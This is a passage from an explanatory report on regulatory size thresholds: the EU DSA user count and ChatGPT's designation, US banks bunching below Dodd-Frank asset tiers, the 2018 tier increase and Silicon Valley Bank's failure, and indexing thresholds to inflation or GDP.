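Researchers can't test whether services bunch just below the threshold, as they can with mergers or banks, because fewer than 30 services are above it and many below it publish no user figures. Commercial traffic estimates can show that a reported figure is implausible, for example if they put a service at 90 million users when it reports 40 million, but they are too rough to distinguish 43 million from 47 million. Independent audits would help, but services have to pay for them only after designation, so those just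 below the threshold face less scrutiny.

### ChatGPT and other AI services

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as very large platforms. All three had declared reaching at least 45 million users, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. They have until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties.

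ChatGPT was far above the threshold. OpenAI reported an average of about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). This figure excludes people who use ChatGPT only for tasks that involve no web search, such as rewriting a letter. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT fits that definition only when it searches the web.

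It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" but does not appear to have separated its functions. They compare it with Snapchat, where the Commission designated the social network but not the private messages. But a designated company must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could be one. If so, OpenAI would have to examine how ChatGPT affects, for example, users' mental health, even in conversations where it did not search the web.

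OpenAI can separate its users more easily than Zalando can, since it can record when its model runs a web search. But OpenAI also influences how often the model searches. Suppose a typical user asks 20 questions a month and the model searches the web on 5 percent of them. About 64 percent of users would trigger at least one search in a month. If OpenAI changed the model to search on 10 percent of questions, the share would rise to 88 percent, and the count would grow by more than a third with no new users.

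A chatbot that never searched the web might fall outside the test and have no user count to report, even if it had 200 million users in the EU. It would not be a search engine, and it would probably not be an online platform either, because the DSA limits that term to services that store what users provide and make it available to the public.

AI features inside a service that the Commission has already designated don't need their own user count to be covered. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings against X over the risks from adding the chatbot Grok to its platform, including manipulated sexual images. The research group AlgorithmWatch is using its right to data from Google's search engine to study whether AI-written summaries draw readers away from news sites. The same AI model can therefore face different rules depending on whether people reach it through a large platform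 or through its own app.

### Does the threshold drift?

The EU's population has grown by less than 1 percent since 2020 and the threshold hasn't changed, but the number of services covered has grown much faster. In April 2023, the Commission made its first designations, which covered two search engines and, according to PPC Land's *Court upholds Zalando very large online platform status*, 17 platforms. By December 2025, the list had 22 platforms and two search engines, even after Stripchat's removal. The Commission added WhatsApp in January 2026 and three more services in August. If it made no other changes in between, it now supervises 25 platforms and three search engines.

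Lawmakers intended most of this growth. The Chinese marketplace Temu opened in the EU in 2023, and the European Commission had designated it by the middle of 2024 because tens of millions of people had started using it. The threshold is a number of users, so inflation cannot push a service over it. A service that passes 45 million users reaches a tenth of the EU's population, if the count is right.

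Changes in how users are counted, or in a product's design, are more troubling. A retailer with 60 million visitors that sells only its own goods has no countable users. If it starts to list a few outside sellers' products on the same pages and can't tell who sees them, the Zalando ruling allows the Commission to count all 60 million, even though the retailer's audience hasn't changed and the new risk may be small. Automated traffic could also become harder to classify as people send AI agents to shop or read for them. The DSA lets companies leave out bots but does not specify whether a person using an agent has been "exposed" to the content the agent loads.

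Fast growth is a separate problem, because the count is an average over the past six months. If a service grows by 10 percent a month, its latest monthly figure is already about 56 million when its average reaches 45 million. The service may then take up to six more months to publish that average. The DSA's drafters expected this and let the Commission ask fast-growing services for more frequent figures.

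More frequent user figures would have done little to speed up ChatGPT's designation. OpenAI reported 41.3 million monthly users of its search function for the six months to March 2025, just below the threshold, and 120.4 million for the following six months. It published the second figure in October 2025, but the DSA sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, and the Commission took ten more months to designate the service. The extra duties apply only from January 2027.

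## Do banks hold their assets below the regulatory tiers?

After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed new rules on banks at $10 billion in assets, an unusual number of US banks stayed just below that figure. Most of them slowed their growth as they approached the threshold and crossed it later, often by buying another bank. There is similar evidence that banks avoided thresholds at $250 million, $50 billion and $100 billion, and this avoidance appeared and disappeared as regulators created and removed thresholds.

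### What changed at $10 billion and $50 billion

Congress passed Dodd-Frank after the 2008 financial crisis. As the law originally stood, a bank that grew past $10 billion faced four main changes:

- **Debit-card fees.** The Federal Reserve capped what the bank could collect from shops when its customers paid by debit card.
- **A new regulator.** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces 19 sets of consumer rules and has a 924-page manual for its examiners, began to inspect the bank.
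- **Stress tests.** After four quarters in a row above the threshold, the bank had to estimate every year how it would fare in a recession or other crisis, and publish the results.
- **Governance.** The bank needed a risk committee with independent directors.

The Federal Reserve added stricter capital and liquidity requirements and further stress tests once a bank's assets reached $50 billion. The bank also had to write an annual plan for how it could be wound up if it failed.

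The debit-card cap is the easiest of these to price. It limits the fee to 21 cents plus 0.05 percent of the purchase, or 23 cents on a $40 purchase. According to the Federal Reserve's *Average Interchange Fee per Transaction Chart* (2025), the average fee in 2024 was 23 cents under the cap and 51 cents for exempt transactions. Suppose a bank has $9.9 billion in assets and its customers make 40 million debit purchases a year. If it grew by just 2 percent, it would pass $10 billion and, at those averages, lose 28 cents per purchase, or $11.2 million a year.

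The gap between the average exempt fee and the average capped fee was 19 cents when the cap took effect in late 2011. It has since widened by nearly half because exempt fees have risen while capped fees have stayed flat. The incentive to stay below the threshold can therefore grow even if the threshold and the rule stay the same.

The gap may soon widen again. In October 2026, a federal appeals court struck down the cap, which merchants had long argued was too high (Law360, *8th Circ. Says Fed Must Rewrite Debit Swipe-Fee Cap*). The case began with a truck stop in North Dakota (KFGO, *Appeals court upholds ruling in favor of North Dakota truck stop*, 2026). If the Federal Reserve responds with a lower cap, a bank that crosses $10 billion will lose more fee revenue on every debit purchase.

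### Waiting below $10 billion

Morgan and Yang (2016), in Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion*, looked at banks with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets, counting each bank once per quarter. In about the five years before Dodd-Frank, 48 percent of these observations were below $10 billion, compared with 77 percent in a similar period afterward. They found no such shift among banks with $7 billion to $9 billion or $11 billion to $13 billion in assets, so a general change in bank sizes is unlikely to explain it.

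Banks just below the $10 billion threshold also became less likely to cross it. Before the law, 25 of 167 observations between $9 billion and $10 billion (15 percent) came from banks that spent the next four quarters above $10 billion. After the law, the figure was 16 of 217 (7 percent).

Each bank is counted once a quarter, so a bank that spent two years at $9.8 billion appears eight times in these numbers. A small group of banks that stayed just below the threshold could therefore account for much of the change. The statistical tests probably overstate how certain the result is, because a bank's size in one quarter depends heavily on its size in the previous one. But Alvero and colleagues found the same excess at $10 billion using data that covered a longer period.

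It is less clear what banks gave up to stay small. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (*Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, 2018) found that banks just below the thresholds made loans at a slower pace and charged higher interest rates on commercial loans. The higher rates would mean that borrowers paid for some of the banks' efforts to avoid the thresholds.

Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, also found that banks grew more slowly as they approached $10 billion, but they disagree with the other study about loans. They found that banks limited their growth mainly by taking in deposits more slowly, and then bought fewer bonds and other investments. They found no unusual change in small-business lending or in loan rates. Both results could be right, because the other study's interest rates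 came from syndicated loans, which several banks make together to one large borrower. A bank trying to stay small might charge large companies more without changing its loans to small businesses.

Banks that held their assets below a regulatory threshold reported a lower return on those assets than they otherwise would have. Small borrowers may also pay more once a bank crosses a threshold. *Regulatory Thresholds and the Supply of Small Business Credit* (Dhasmana, 2026) found that banks raised the spreads on small-business loans when they crossed $10 billion.

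A company can't get under Dodd-Frank's $10 billion threshold by dividing its assets among several banks it owns, because the law adds them together. Two banks with $6 billion each count as $12 billion. To stay below the threshold, a banking group generally has to hold fewer assets in total. California's privacy law combines affiliates only in some cases, which leaves more room for splitting.

### Crossing by merger

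Very few banks stayed below the $10 billion threshold for good. Of 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion in assets before 2015, Ballew and colleagues found only three still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. The count probably slightly overstates how common crossing was, since it would miss any bank that sold itself to a competitor. But it fits a pattern of banks growing slowly up to the threshold and then quickly past it.

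Most of the fast growth came from acquisitions. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Nicoletti explained that many of the new costs are fixed, so a larger bank can bear them more easily. If stress tests and examinations cost $3 million a year, a bank that grows slowly to $10.1 billion would pay about $300 for every $1 million of assets, while one that reaches $13 billion by buying a competitor would pay about $230.

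A merger spreads the cost of examiners and stress tests over a larger bank, but it increases the revenue lost to the debit-card cap. The cap reduces the bank's revenue from each purchase by a similar amount however large the bank becomes, and after a merger it also applies to the acquired bank's customers. If those customers make 12 million debit purchases a year, the acquiring bank loses another $3.4 million a year that the smaller bank could have kept by staying independent.

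A bank that has waited below the $10 billion threshold still has good reason to cross it in one large jump. If it grows only from $9.9 billion to $10.1 billion, it takes on the full cost of the rules in return for the profit on $200 million of new assets. At the average profit of 1.6 cents per dollar of assets, that is $3.2 million, far less than the $11.2 million it would lose in debit fees alone.

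Ballew and colleagues found that banks crossing the threshold bought larger and riskier banks. *Bright Lines* (2018), a policy brief on the same subject, reports that they also paid more for them than similar buyers had before 2010. This may be because a buyer that needs to gain several billion dollars in assets at once has fewer targets to choose from.

Marsh and Jacobs (2026), in *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?*, followed banks that had less than $10 billion in assets in mid-2010 and still existed at the end of 2024. Sixty-one of them had crossed the threshold. The table shows the growth of the median bank in each group.

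| Size at the end of 2024 | Growth per year | Growth per year without mergers |
|---|---|---|
| Still below $10 billion | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| $10 billion to $50 billion (57 banks) | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| Above $50 billion (4 banks) | 17% | about 7% |

Excluding mergers, the 57 banks in the middle row grew hardly any faster than the banks that stayed below the threshold. A bank that began with $4 billion and grew 9.9 percent a year would have had nearly $16 billion by the end of 2024. At 4.6 percent, it would have had less than $8 billion and stayed well below the threshold.

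These figures don't prove that the threshold caused the mergers. US banks have been buying each other for decades, and any list of banks that grew a lot will include many that made acquisitions. Ballew and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing banks over time. They show that acquisitions by banks near the threshold increased after Dodd-Frank relative to those by other banks.

The threshold also directly affects only a small share of banks. Marsh and Jacobs report that 95 percent of US banks have assets of $6 billion or less.

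### What the bunching implies about costs

Alvero and colleagues used the excess of banks below each threshold to estimate what the rules cost. They estimate that banks that would otherwise have had between $10 billion and about $11 billion in assets kept their assets below $10 billion.

In the model, the largest of those banks gave up little profit, because a bank attracts more deposits only by paying a higher interest rate, so its last deposits add very little. Suppose that without the rules this bank would have $10.95 billion in assets and earn 1.62 cents on each dollar, or $177.4 million a year. If it stops at $10 billion, it can pay depositors slightly less and earn about 1.77 cents on each dollar, or $176.7 million. It gives up nearly 9 percent of its assets but only 0.4 percent of its profit. The bank is indifferent between stopping and crossing, so the rules must cost it about 0.4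 percent of its profit.

The published estimate of the cost of regulation is 0.41 percent of annual profits when a bank reaches $10 billion in assets, and a further 0.11 percent at $50 billion. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the total is $4.16 million a year, about the cost of employing 52 compliance officers. Surveys of the industry gave much higher figures, from 1.8 to 9.9 percent of profits, but Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks exaggerated to win looser rules.

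Banks do have that motive, but 0.41 percent, or about $650,000 a year for a bank with $10 billion in assets, is probably too low. Morgan and Yang cite a study by Federal Reserve economists that estimated the income lost to the debit-card cap at about $10 billion a year, after allowing for higher fees elsewhere. The banks above the threshold held more than $10 trillion in assets at the time. If the loss was roughly proportional to assets, a bank right at the threshold would lose somewhat less than $10 million a year, or around 5 percent of its profit. That is within the range of the surveys, and it excludes the cost of examinations and stress tests.

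The most likely explanation is that staying small costs more than the model assumes. In the model, a bank can drop its least profitable business and lose almost nothing, but a real bank that turns depositors away may lose them for good, along with the mortgages and business loans they would have taken out later. If banks accepted those losses to stay below the threshold, the rules must have cost them more than 0.41 percent.

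The surveys are not directly comparable with the bunching estimates either. Bunching reflects only the extra cost of crossing a particular threshold, while banks may have included the cost of rules that apply at every size in their survey answers.

Alvero and colleagues used accounting records to compare spending on lawyers, data processing, auditing and staff at banks above and below $10 billion in assets, and found no clear increase at the larger banks after Dodd-Frank. This evidence is inconclusive because a comparison of expenses would miss the income a bank loses by holding more capital or collecting lower debit fees.

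### The $250 million threshold of 1995

An earlier threshold for much smaller banks offers more data, because there are thousands of such banks. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 encourages banks to lend throughout the communities they serve, including in poorer neighborhoods. Regulators consider a bank's record of doing so when it asks to open a branch or merge.

In 1995 regulators divided banks into two tiers at $250 million in assets. They examined large banks every two years instead of every five, and judged their investments and branches as well as their lending. Large banks also had to disclose where they made their small-business loans. A bank counted as large only if it ended both of the previous years at or above the threshold, so one that went over every other year could stay in the small tier indefinitely.

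Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra (2022), in *Strategically Staying Small*, found that banks bunched below $250 million in assets from 1996 to 2004, but not before the reform, and not at $150 million or $350 million. By comparing the sizes of banks before and after 1995, they estimated that about 600 yearly observations were below the threshold because of the rule, or roughly 66 banks in an average year. The standard curve-fitting method gave an estimate of 410 observations.

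Banks that had between $200 million and $250 million in assets just before the reform then grew 4.4 percentage points a year more slowly, compared with other small banks. The effect is large, since the average bank in the data grew about 6 percent a year after inflation. The slowdown began in 1995, with no sign of it in earlier years.

Here the banks did cut lending, including to the people the law was meant to help. Banks near the threshold rejected 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points more of the mortgage applications that would have counted toward their record of lending to poorer borrowers and neighborhoods. Banks rejected about 13 percent of all applications on average, so the increase was at least a tenth. Other banks in the same neighborhoods did not make up the difference.

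Cespedes and colleagues also looked for effects on local economies. In counties with more branches of these banks, the share of businesses with fewer than 20 employees fell slightly. The number of patents granted to individual inventors, who often depend on small banks for funding, fell by 4.1 to 4.4 percent. The patent result is less secure than the others. Many things besides bank lending affect how much people invent, and an earlier version of the paper, summarized in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small*, estimated a larger fall of 4.9 to 7.1 percent.

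Regulators changed the tiers again in 2005. Banks with between $250 million and $1 billion in assets moved into a new middle tier with lighter tests, which exempted about 1,500 of them from the full examination. The bunching at $250 million disappeared, but none appeared at $1 billion, even though the strictest tests now began there.

The reason may be that banks near $1 billion had already spent ten years under the strict tests. They had bought the software and trained the staff, so they would have saved little by shrinking to escape the tests. If so, firms that have never complied with a rule are more likely to avoid its threshold than firms that already comply. Cespedes and colleagues could not confirm this explanation. They also found that banks just below $250 million earned more on their loans than other banks, and they interpret this as a sign that some of the costs recur every year.

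### Bunching after the thresholds moved

In 2018 and 2019, Congress and the regulators raised the threshold for the strictest rules from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets and added further tiers at $250 billion and $700 billion. If the rules had been causing banks to bunch just below $50 billion, the bunching should have moved to the new thresholds.

The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026) compares the four years before the new tiers took effect in 2020 with the four years after.

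| Threshold | Bunching, 2016–2019 | Bunching, 2020–2023 | Banks that grew past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion (removed) | Clear | Weaker | Roughly doubled |
| $100 billion (new) | None | Clear | 4 before, 5 after |
| $250 billion (new) | Slight | Somewhat stronger | 2 before, 4 after |

Before the change, about 75 percent of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. Assuming the number of banks falls with the square of their size, about 60 percent would have been below $50 billion without any avoidance.

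Alvero and colleagues found a similar change, though they had only a year of data after the 2018 law. The estimated cost of crossing $50 billion in assets almost disappeared. The cost of crossing $10 billion, where Congress had relaxed some rules and kept others, fell by about half.

Banks bunched more just below $100 billion than just below $250 billion, probably because the rules change more at $100 billion. A bank that passes $100 billion faces the Federal Reserve's own stress tests and a set of liquidity requirements for the first time, while passing $250 billion mostly brings stricter versions of rules the bank already follows. This somewhat supports spreading requirements over several tiers, since a bank has less reason to avoid a small increase in requirements.

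The evidence is thinner at $100 billion than at $10 billion, because few US banks are close to $100 billion in assets. The largest cluster of banks after 2020 was around $90 billion, not $99 billion. Banks may have been leaving a margin for unexpected deposits, but three or four banks that happened to stay around that size for several years would produce the same cluster.

It is also hard to tell how many banks the new thresholds held back. Nine crossings at $100 billion and six at $250 billion are too few to show whether crossing became more or less common. Pandemic deposits and then inflation swelled bank assets from 2020 onward, so some banks may have crossed without intending to. Gene Ludwig, a former chief bank regulator who now advises and invests in financial companies, told Advisor Perspectives (2025) that outdated thresholds force banks to choose between limiting their ambitions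 and outgrowing their category.

Critics of size thresholds consider this behavior wasteful. *Regulatory Tripwires*, a law article, argues that banks slow their growth and rearrange their balance sheets in response to thresholds that have little to do with risk. Morgan and Yang point out that slower growth might be useful among very large banks, because their failure can endanger the financial system. They quote Jeremy Stein, a former Federal Reserve governor, who compared capital requirements that rise with size to a progressive tax on being large.

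Stein's argument applies better at $250 billion than at $10 billion, because nobody considers a $10 billion bank a threat to the financial system. It also depends on the rules resulting in smaller banks, which is doubtful when banks respond by merging. Even without counting mergers, Alvero and colleagues calculated that Dodd-Frank would slightly increase the share of assets held by banks above $50 billion, because medium-sized banks would limit their growth and fewer small banks would open.

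## What happened when the bank tiers were raised?

In 2018, Congress raised the asset threshold for the strictest US bank rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) then nearly quadrupled in size under lighter rules than the earlier law would have required, and failed in March 2023. Two Federal Reserve officials, each while in charge of bank supervision, have given opposite accounts of whether the lighter rules contributed to the failure.

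### From $50 billion to $250 billion

Labonte and Perkins trace many of the current bank thresholds to two laws, Dodd-Frank and the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of 2018.

Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold for stricter standards grouped regional lenders with JPMorgan Chase, which was about 40 times the size of the smallest of them. By 2018, inflation had cut the threshold's value to about $43 billion in 2010 dollars.

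Regional banks lobbied for years to raise the threshold. In 2015, when SVB had about $40 billion in assets, its chief executive, Greg Becker, asked a Senate committee for a higher threshold.

The 2018 law passed the Senate by 67 votes to 31. It treated banks differently according to their size:

- **Below $100 billion:** most of the stricter standards ended at once.
- **$100 billion to $250 billion:** the standards ended after 18 months, unless the Federal Reserve chose to keep some of them to protect the financial system or the banks themselves.
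- **$250 billion and above:** the standards still applied automatically.

The number of banks automatically covered by the standards fell from about 38 to about 12. Adjusting the original $50 billion threshold for inflation since 2010 would have raised it to about $58 billion, and adjusting it for economic growth would have raised it to a little under $70 billion. Even the lower of the two new thresholds, $100 billion, was far above both figures. Supporters of the increase thought $50 billion had been too low from the start, because the failure of a bank that size would not endanger the financial system.

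### The four categories of 2019

In October 2019, the Federal Reserve and the other bank regulators sorted banks with at least $100 billion in assets into four categories and stopped using total assets as the only test.

| Category | Which banks | Example | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system | JPMorgan Chase | The strictest rules, including extra capital |
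| II | At least $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity | Northern Trust | Yearly stress tests and the full liquidity rule |
| III | At least $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet commitments | PNC | Yearly stress tests and a full or slightly reduced liquidity rule |
| IV | Other banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets | SVB, from 2021 | A stress test every two years, and usually no liquidity rule |

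Short-term wholesale funding is money a bank borrows for short periods, mostly from other financial firms and large investors, who can withdraw it quickly. The liquidity rule requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

The additional measures can matter more than assets. Northern Trust had about $155 billion in assets at the end of 2022, much less than SVB, but its international business put it in Category II, two categories higher. A bank that wants to avoid Category II therefore has to limit its foreign business as well as its assets.

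None of the additional measures moved SVB into a stricter category, even though its customers were unusually likely to withdraw their money all at once. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, and many belonged to technology companies backed by the same venture capital investors.

### How SVB grew through the tiers

Startups raised huge sums from investors during the pandemic and deposited much of the money at SVB. The bank's assets tripled in two years.

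| Date | SVB's assets | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | $57 billion | Newly exempt from most of the stricter standards |
| End of 2020 | $115.5 billion | Still exempt, because its average was below $100 billion |
| Mid-2021 | $163 billion | In Category IV, with time to comply |
| July 2022 | More than $210 billion | Had to run its own liquidity stress tests |
| March 2023 | About $210 billion | Failed |
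| 2024 | | The Federal Reserve would have run its first stress test of the bank |

The Federal Reserve assigns a bank to a category based on its average assets over four quarters. SVB's assets at the end of each quarter of 2020 were $75 billion, $86 billion, $97 billion and $115.5 billion, an average of about $93 billion. One quarter later, the average reached $110 billion, but the bank had $142 billion. Averaging keeps a brief rise in deposits from changing a bank's category, but, like the DSA's six-month average, it lags behind fast growth.

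Phase-in periods added a longer delay. A bank that entered Category IV in the first half of 2021 became subject to the Federal Reserve's stress tests in January 2023. But Category IV banks take the test only in even-numbered years, so SVB's first test would have come in 2024, more than three years after it passed $100 billion in assets.

As SVB grew, its supervision also moved in 2021 from the Federal Reserve's group for regional banks to its group for large banks, so a new team had to learn about the bank while it was growing fastest. After SVB failed, the inspector general reviewed the Federal Reserve's supervision of the bank and made recommendations about moving banks between the two groups, which the Federal Reserve accepted (Federal Reserve OIG (2023)).

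### The failure

SVB invested much of its new money in long-term bonds when interest rates were low. When rates rise, these bonds lose value because investors can buy new ones that pay more. A ten-year bond bought for $100 that pays 1.5 percent a year is worth about $80 if new bonds pay 4 percent. The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate by more than four percentage points in the year from March 2022. By the end of 2022, SVB's unrealized losses were about as large as its shareholders' equity.

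On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the day after that, according to a letter from US senators published by the Senate Banking Committee. Together, these sums were about four-fifths of the bank's deposits. California's bank regulator closed SVB on March 10.

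The federal government then guaranteed all of SVB's deposits, including those above the usual $250,000 insurance limit, because it feared the panic would spread. When Congress passed the 2018 law, it had assumed that banks of this size did not pose that danger.

### The 2023 review

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review that appeared in April 2023. According to Finadium, it reached four main conclusions. SVB's board and managers failed to manage their risks. Supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was becoming. When they found problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. Finally, the 2019 categories and a change in supervisory policy had made supervision less effective, partly by lowering standards.

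Part of the last conclusion is that the lighter rules let SVB hold less cash and capital. The review's staff estimated that under the earlier rules, the bank would have had to meet the full liquidity rule, and would have been about 9 percent short in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. It would also have had to subtract some of its unrealized losses from its capital, reducing that capital by about $1.9 billion.

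The other claim is that the policy change made supervisors more hesitant. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

Barr also wrote that the 2019 framework had not accounted for how far SVB's failure would threaten other banks, as quoted in Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. The review found that stricter rules would probably have made the bank stronger, but did not say they would have saved it. The Federal Reserve (2023) cautioned that its staff had written the review in under seven weeks, with the benefit of hindsight, and that a longer study might reach different conclusions.

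### The case that the existing rules were enough

Others blame SVB's managers and supervisors, who had the information and powers they needed under the rules then in force. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that supervisors had been assertive about the bank's procedures but not about the risks most likely to make it fail.

When SVB began running the required liquidity tests in July 2022, it failed them, and its managers later switched to more favorable assumptions. They had already done something similar with a model that showed too much interest-rate risk. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, the Fed's quarterly screening also flagged SVB's earnings from the first quarter of 2022 and its liquidity from the fourth quarter. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as similar banks.

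Supervisors can order a bank of any size to reduce a dangerous risk. Even without the liquidity rule, they could have told SVB to hold fewer long-term bonds or more cash.

An earlier stress test might not have helped either. The Federal Reserve's main scenarios in those years combined a deep recession with falling interest rates. Falling rates would have raised the value of SVB's bonds, so the bank could have done well in the test and still been exposed to rising rates.

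### Bowman's account in 2026

Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, commissioned a new review from the consulting firm Starling. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the earlier review as rushed and limited in scope.

In a September 2026 speech, Bowman said Starling had found that supervisors knew, or should have known, about SVB's vulnerabilities by March 2022. They did not act in time because they thought doing nothing was personally safer than making a mistake, and because it was unclear who had the authority to decide. Bowman said the 2018 law did not cause the delays (Once (2026), in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*).

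EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026) describes the fuller account Bowman gave in October. Supervisors issued 54 findings to SVB from 2019 until its failure, and none required the bank to fix its core financial risks. Most of the findings concerned procedures, governance and controls. Bowman again denied that the law or the 2019 rules had prevented the Federal Reserve from acting, though the assessment was still preliminary.

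Starling's first report reexamined the conclusions of three earlier government reviews and left new findings for later (Campbell 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*). Another interim report drew on interviews with 16 employees of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised SVB. One employee said SVB's risk staff lacked expertise, and another found weaknesses in every part of SVB's liquidity management that they examined in 2021 (McMurray, *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?*).

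By November, the emphasis had shifted somewhat. Bowman told Congress that a second Starling review had found that supervisors took substantial action but failed to resolve the problems because responsibility was divided between Washington and the regional Reserve Banks (EconoTimes, *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*, 2026).

Critics doubt that the new review is independent. In a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators wrote that Starling appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, the Federal Reserve official who designed the 2019 rules. Bowman had voted for those rules, and had argued before the review that Category IV banks needed better supervision rather than higher capital requirements (American Banker). Barr also had a stake in the question, because he had been in charge of supervision for the last eight months before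 SVB failed, and blaming earlier policy reduced his own responsibility.

### Would the old rules have saved SVB?

Bowman's account mostly addresses whether the lighter rules kept supervisors from acting. The 54 findings are good evidence that supervisors were willing to criticize the bank, but they don't show whether those supervisors would have pressed harder under a different policy. The bankregblog post *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* calls this kind of explanation, in which policy held supervisors back, "frustratingly unfalsifiable", because it is hard to tell a supervisor who felt constrained from one who made a mistake.

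Even if Bowman is right about the supervisors, the lighter rules could still have weakened SVB. The estimated liquidity shortfall is based on the bank's balance sheet and the text of the old rule, so supervisors' attitudes don't affect it. An automatic requirement would also have mattered most if supervisors were reluctant to use their judgment.

Meeting the old requirements might not have prevented the run. The full liquidity rule generally assumed that businesses would withdraw about 40 percent of their ordinary uninsured deposits in 30 days. SVB faced withdrawals of about 80 percent of all its deposits in two days, more than any bank that lends or invests most of its deposits can pay out so quickly. The old capital rule would have counted $1.9 billion of unrealized losses but left out about $15 billion on bonds that SVB said it would hold until they matured.

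The old rules could have helped by making the bank sell bonds or raise capital in 2021 or early 2022, when its losses were small and its customers were calm. Nobody can know whether its managers would have done this promptly or switched to more favorable assumptions, as they did with their own tests.

Two other large banks, Signature and First Republic, also failed that spring. Like SVB, they had between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, the range where regulators had eased the rules most recently. But most banks in that range survived under similar rules, so the lighter rules alone were not enough to cause a failure. It seems most likely that bad management and slow supervision were the main causes, and that the lighter rules removed protections that might have limited the damage.

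### Fewer examinations for banks under $6 billion

Congress raised a threshold for much smaller banks in 2026. Regulators normally examine a bank on site every 12 months, but they can wait 18 months if it is small, well managed and well capitalized. The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act raised the size limit for the longer cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion, and regulators added the change to their rules in September, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026).

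The 2018 law set the $3 billion limit. Consumer prices rose about 29 percent between May 2018 and December 2025, so an inflation adjustment would have raised the limit to about $3.9 billion, or roughly $4 billion by September 2026. The new limit is about 50 percent higher than that $4 billion estimate.

Congress has raised this limit by more than inflation each time. The table compares the limits with the original figure adjusted for consumer prices.

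| Year | Limit for the 18-month cycle | The 1991 limit adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1997 | $250 million | $116 million |
| 2007 | $500 million | $147 million |
| 2015 | $1 billion | $172 million |
| 2018 | $3 billion | $182 million |
| 2026 | $6 billion | About $240 million |

Banks have also grown much larger through mergers since 1991, and regulators can now learn more from the data banks send them. A well-run bank with $4 billion in assets would be examined twice in three years instead of three times, which saves staff time for both the bank and its regulator.

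The risk is that a bank's condition can change between examinations. Under an 18-month cycle, regulators who examined a bank in February 2022, just before interest rates began to rise, could have waited until August 2023 to examine it again. Regulators say they will keep monitoring banks remotely between examinations. Monitoring is useful only if someone acts on the warnings, and the Federal Reserve had been getting warnings about SVB's earnings for a year before the bank failed.

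### Slow tightening and sudden loosening

Bank thresholds fixed in dollars tend to tighten slowly with inflation. The affected banks complain, with some justification, until Congress raises the threshold in a single step by far more than inflation would explain.

The jumps also depend on which thresholds Congress happens to reopen. In 2018 it left the $10 billion threshold for the debit-card fee cap unchanged. By the end of 2025, that figure was worth about $6.7 billion in 2010 dollars.

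If the original $50 billion threshold had risen with inflation, it would have covered SVB much sooner. It would have been about $59 billion by the end of 2019, and SVB's assets averaged about $66 billion that year. The bank would have come under the stricter standards before its fastest growth began rather than after it.

More increases are likely. The Federal Reserve plans to revise its thresholds so that banks can grow larger before tougher standards apply (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). It is also preparing a proposal to adjust some of them every five years. When thresholds are rarely adjusted, lawmakers can present a large exemption as an overdue correction for inflation.

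## Should a threshold follow prices, the economy or the regulated industry?

Consumer prices suit a rule aimed at every firm above a certain real size, while nominal GDP (total output at current prices) suits a rule aimed at firms large enough to damage the whole economy. In late 2025 the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, tied a group of its thresholds to consumer prices. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed tying the extra capital it requires from eight very large banks to nominal GDP.

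### What each index keeps constant

Indexing a threshold to prices keeps a firm of constant real size on the same side of it. This makes sense if harm depends on the firm's own size. Repaying a failed bank's depositors, for example, costs no less because the rest of the economy has grown.

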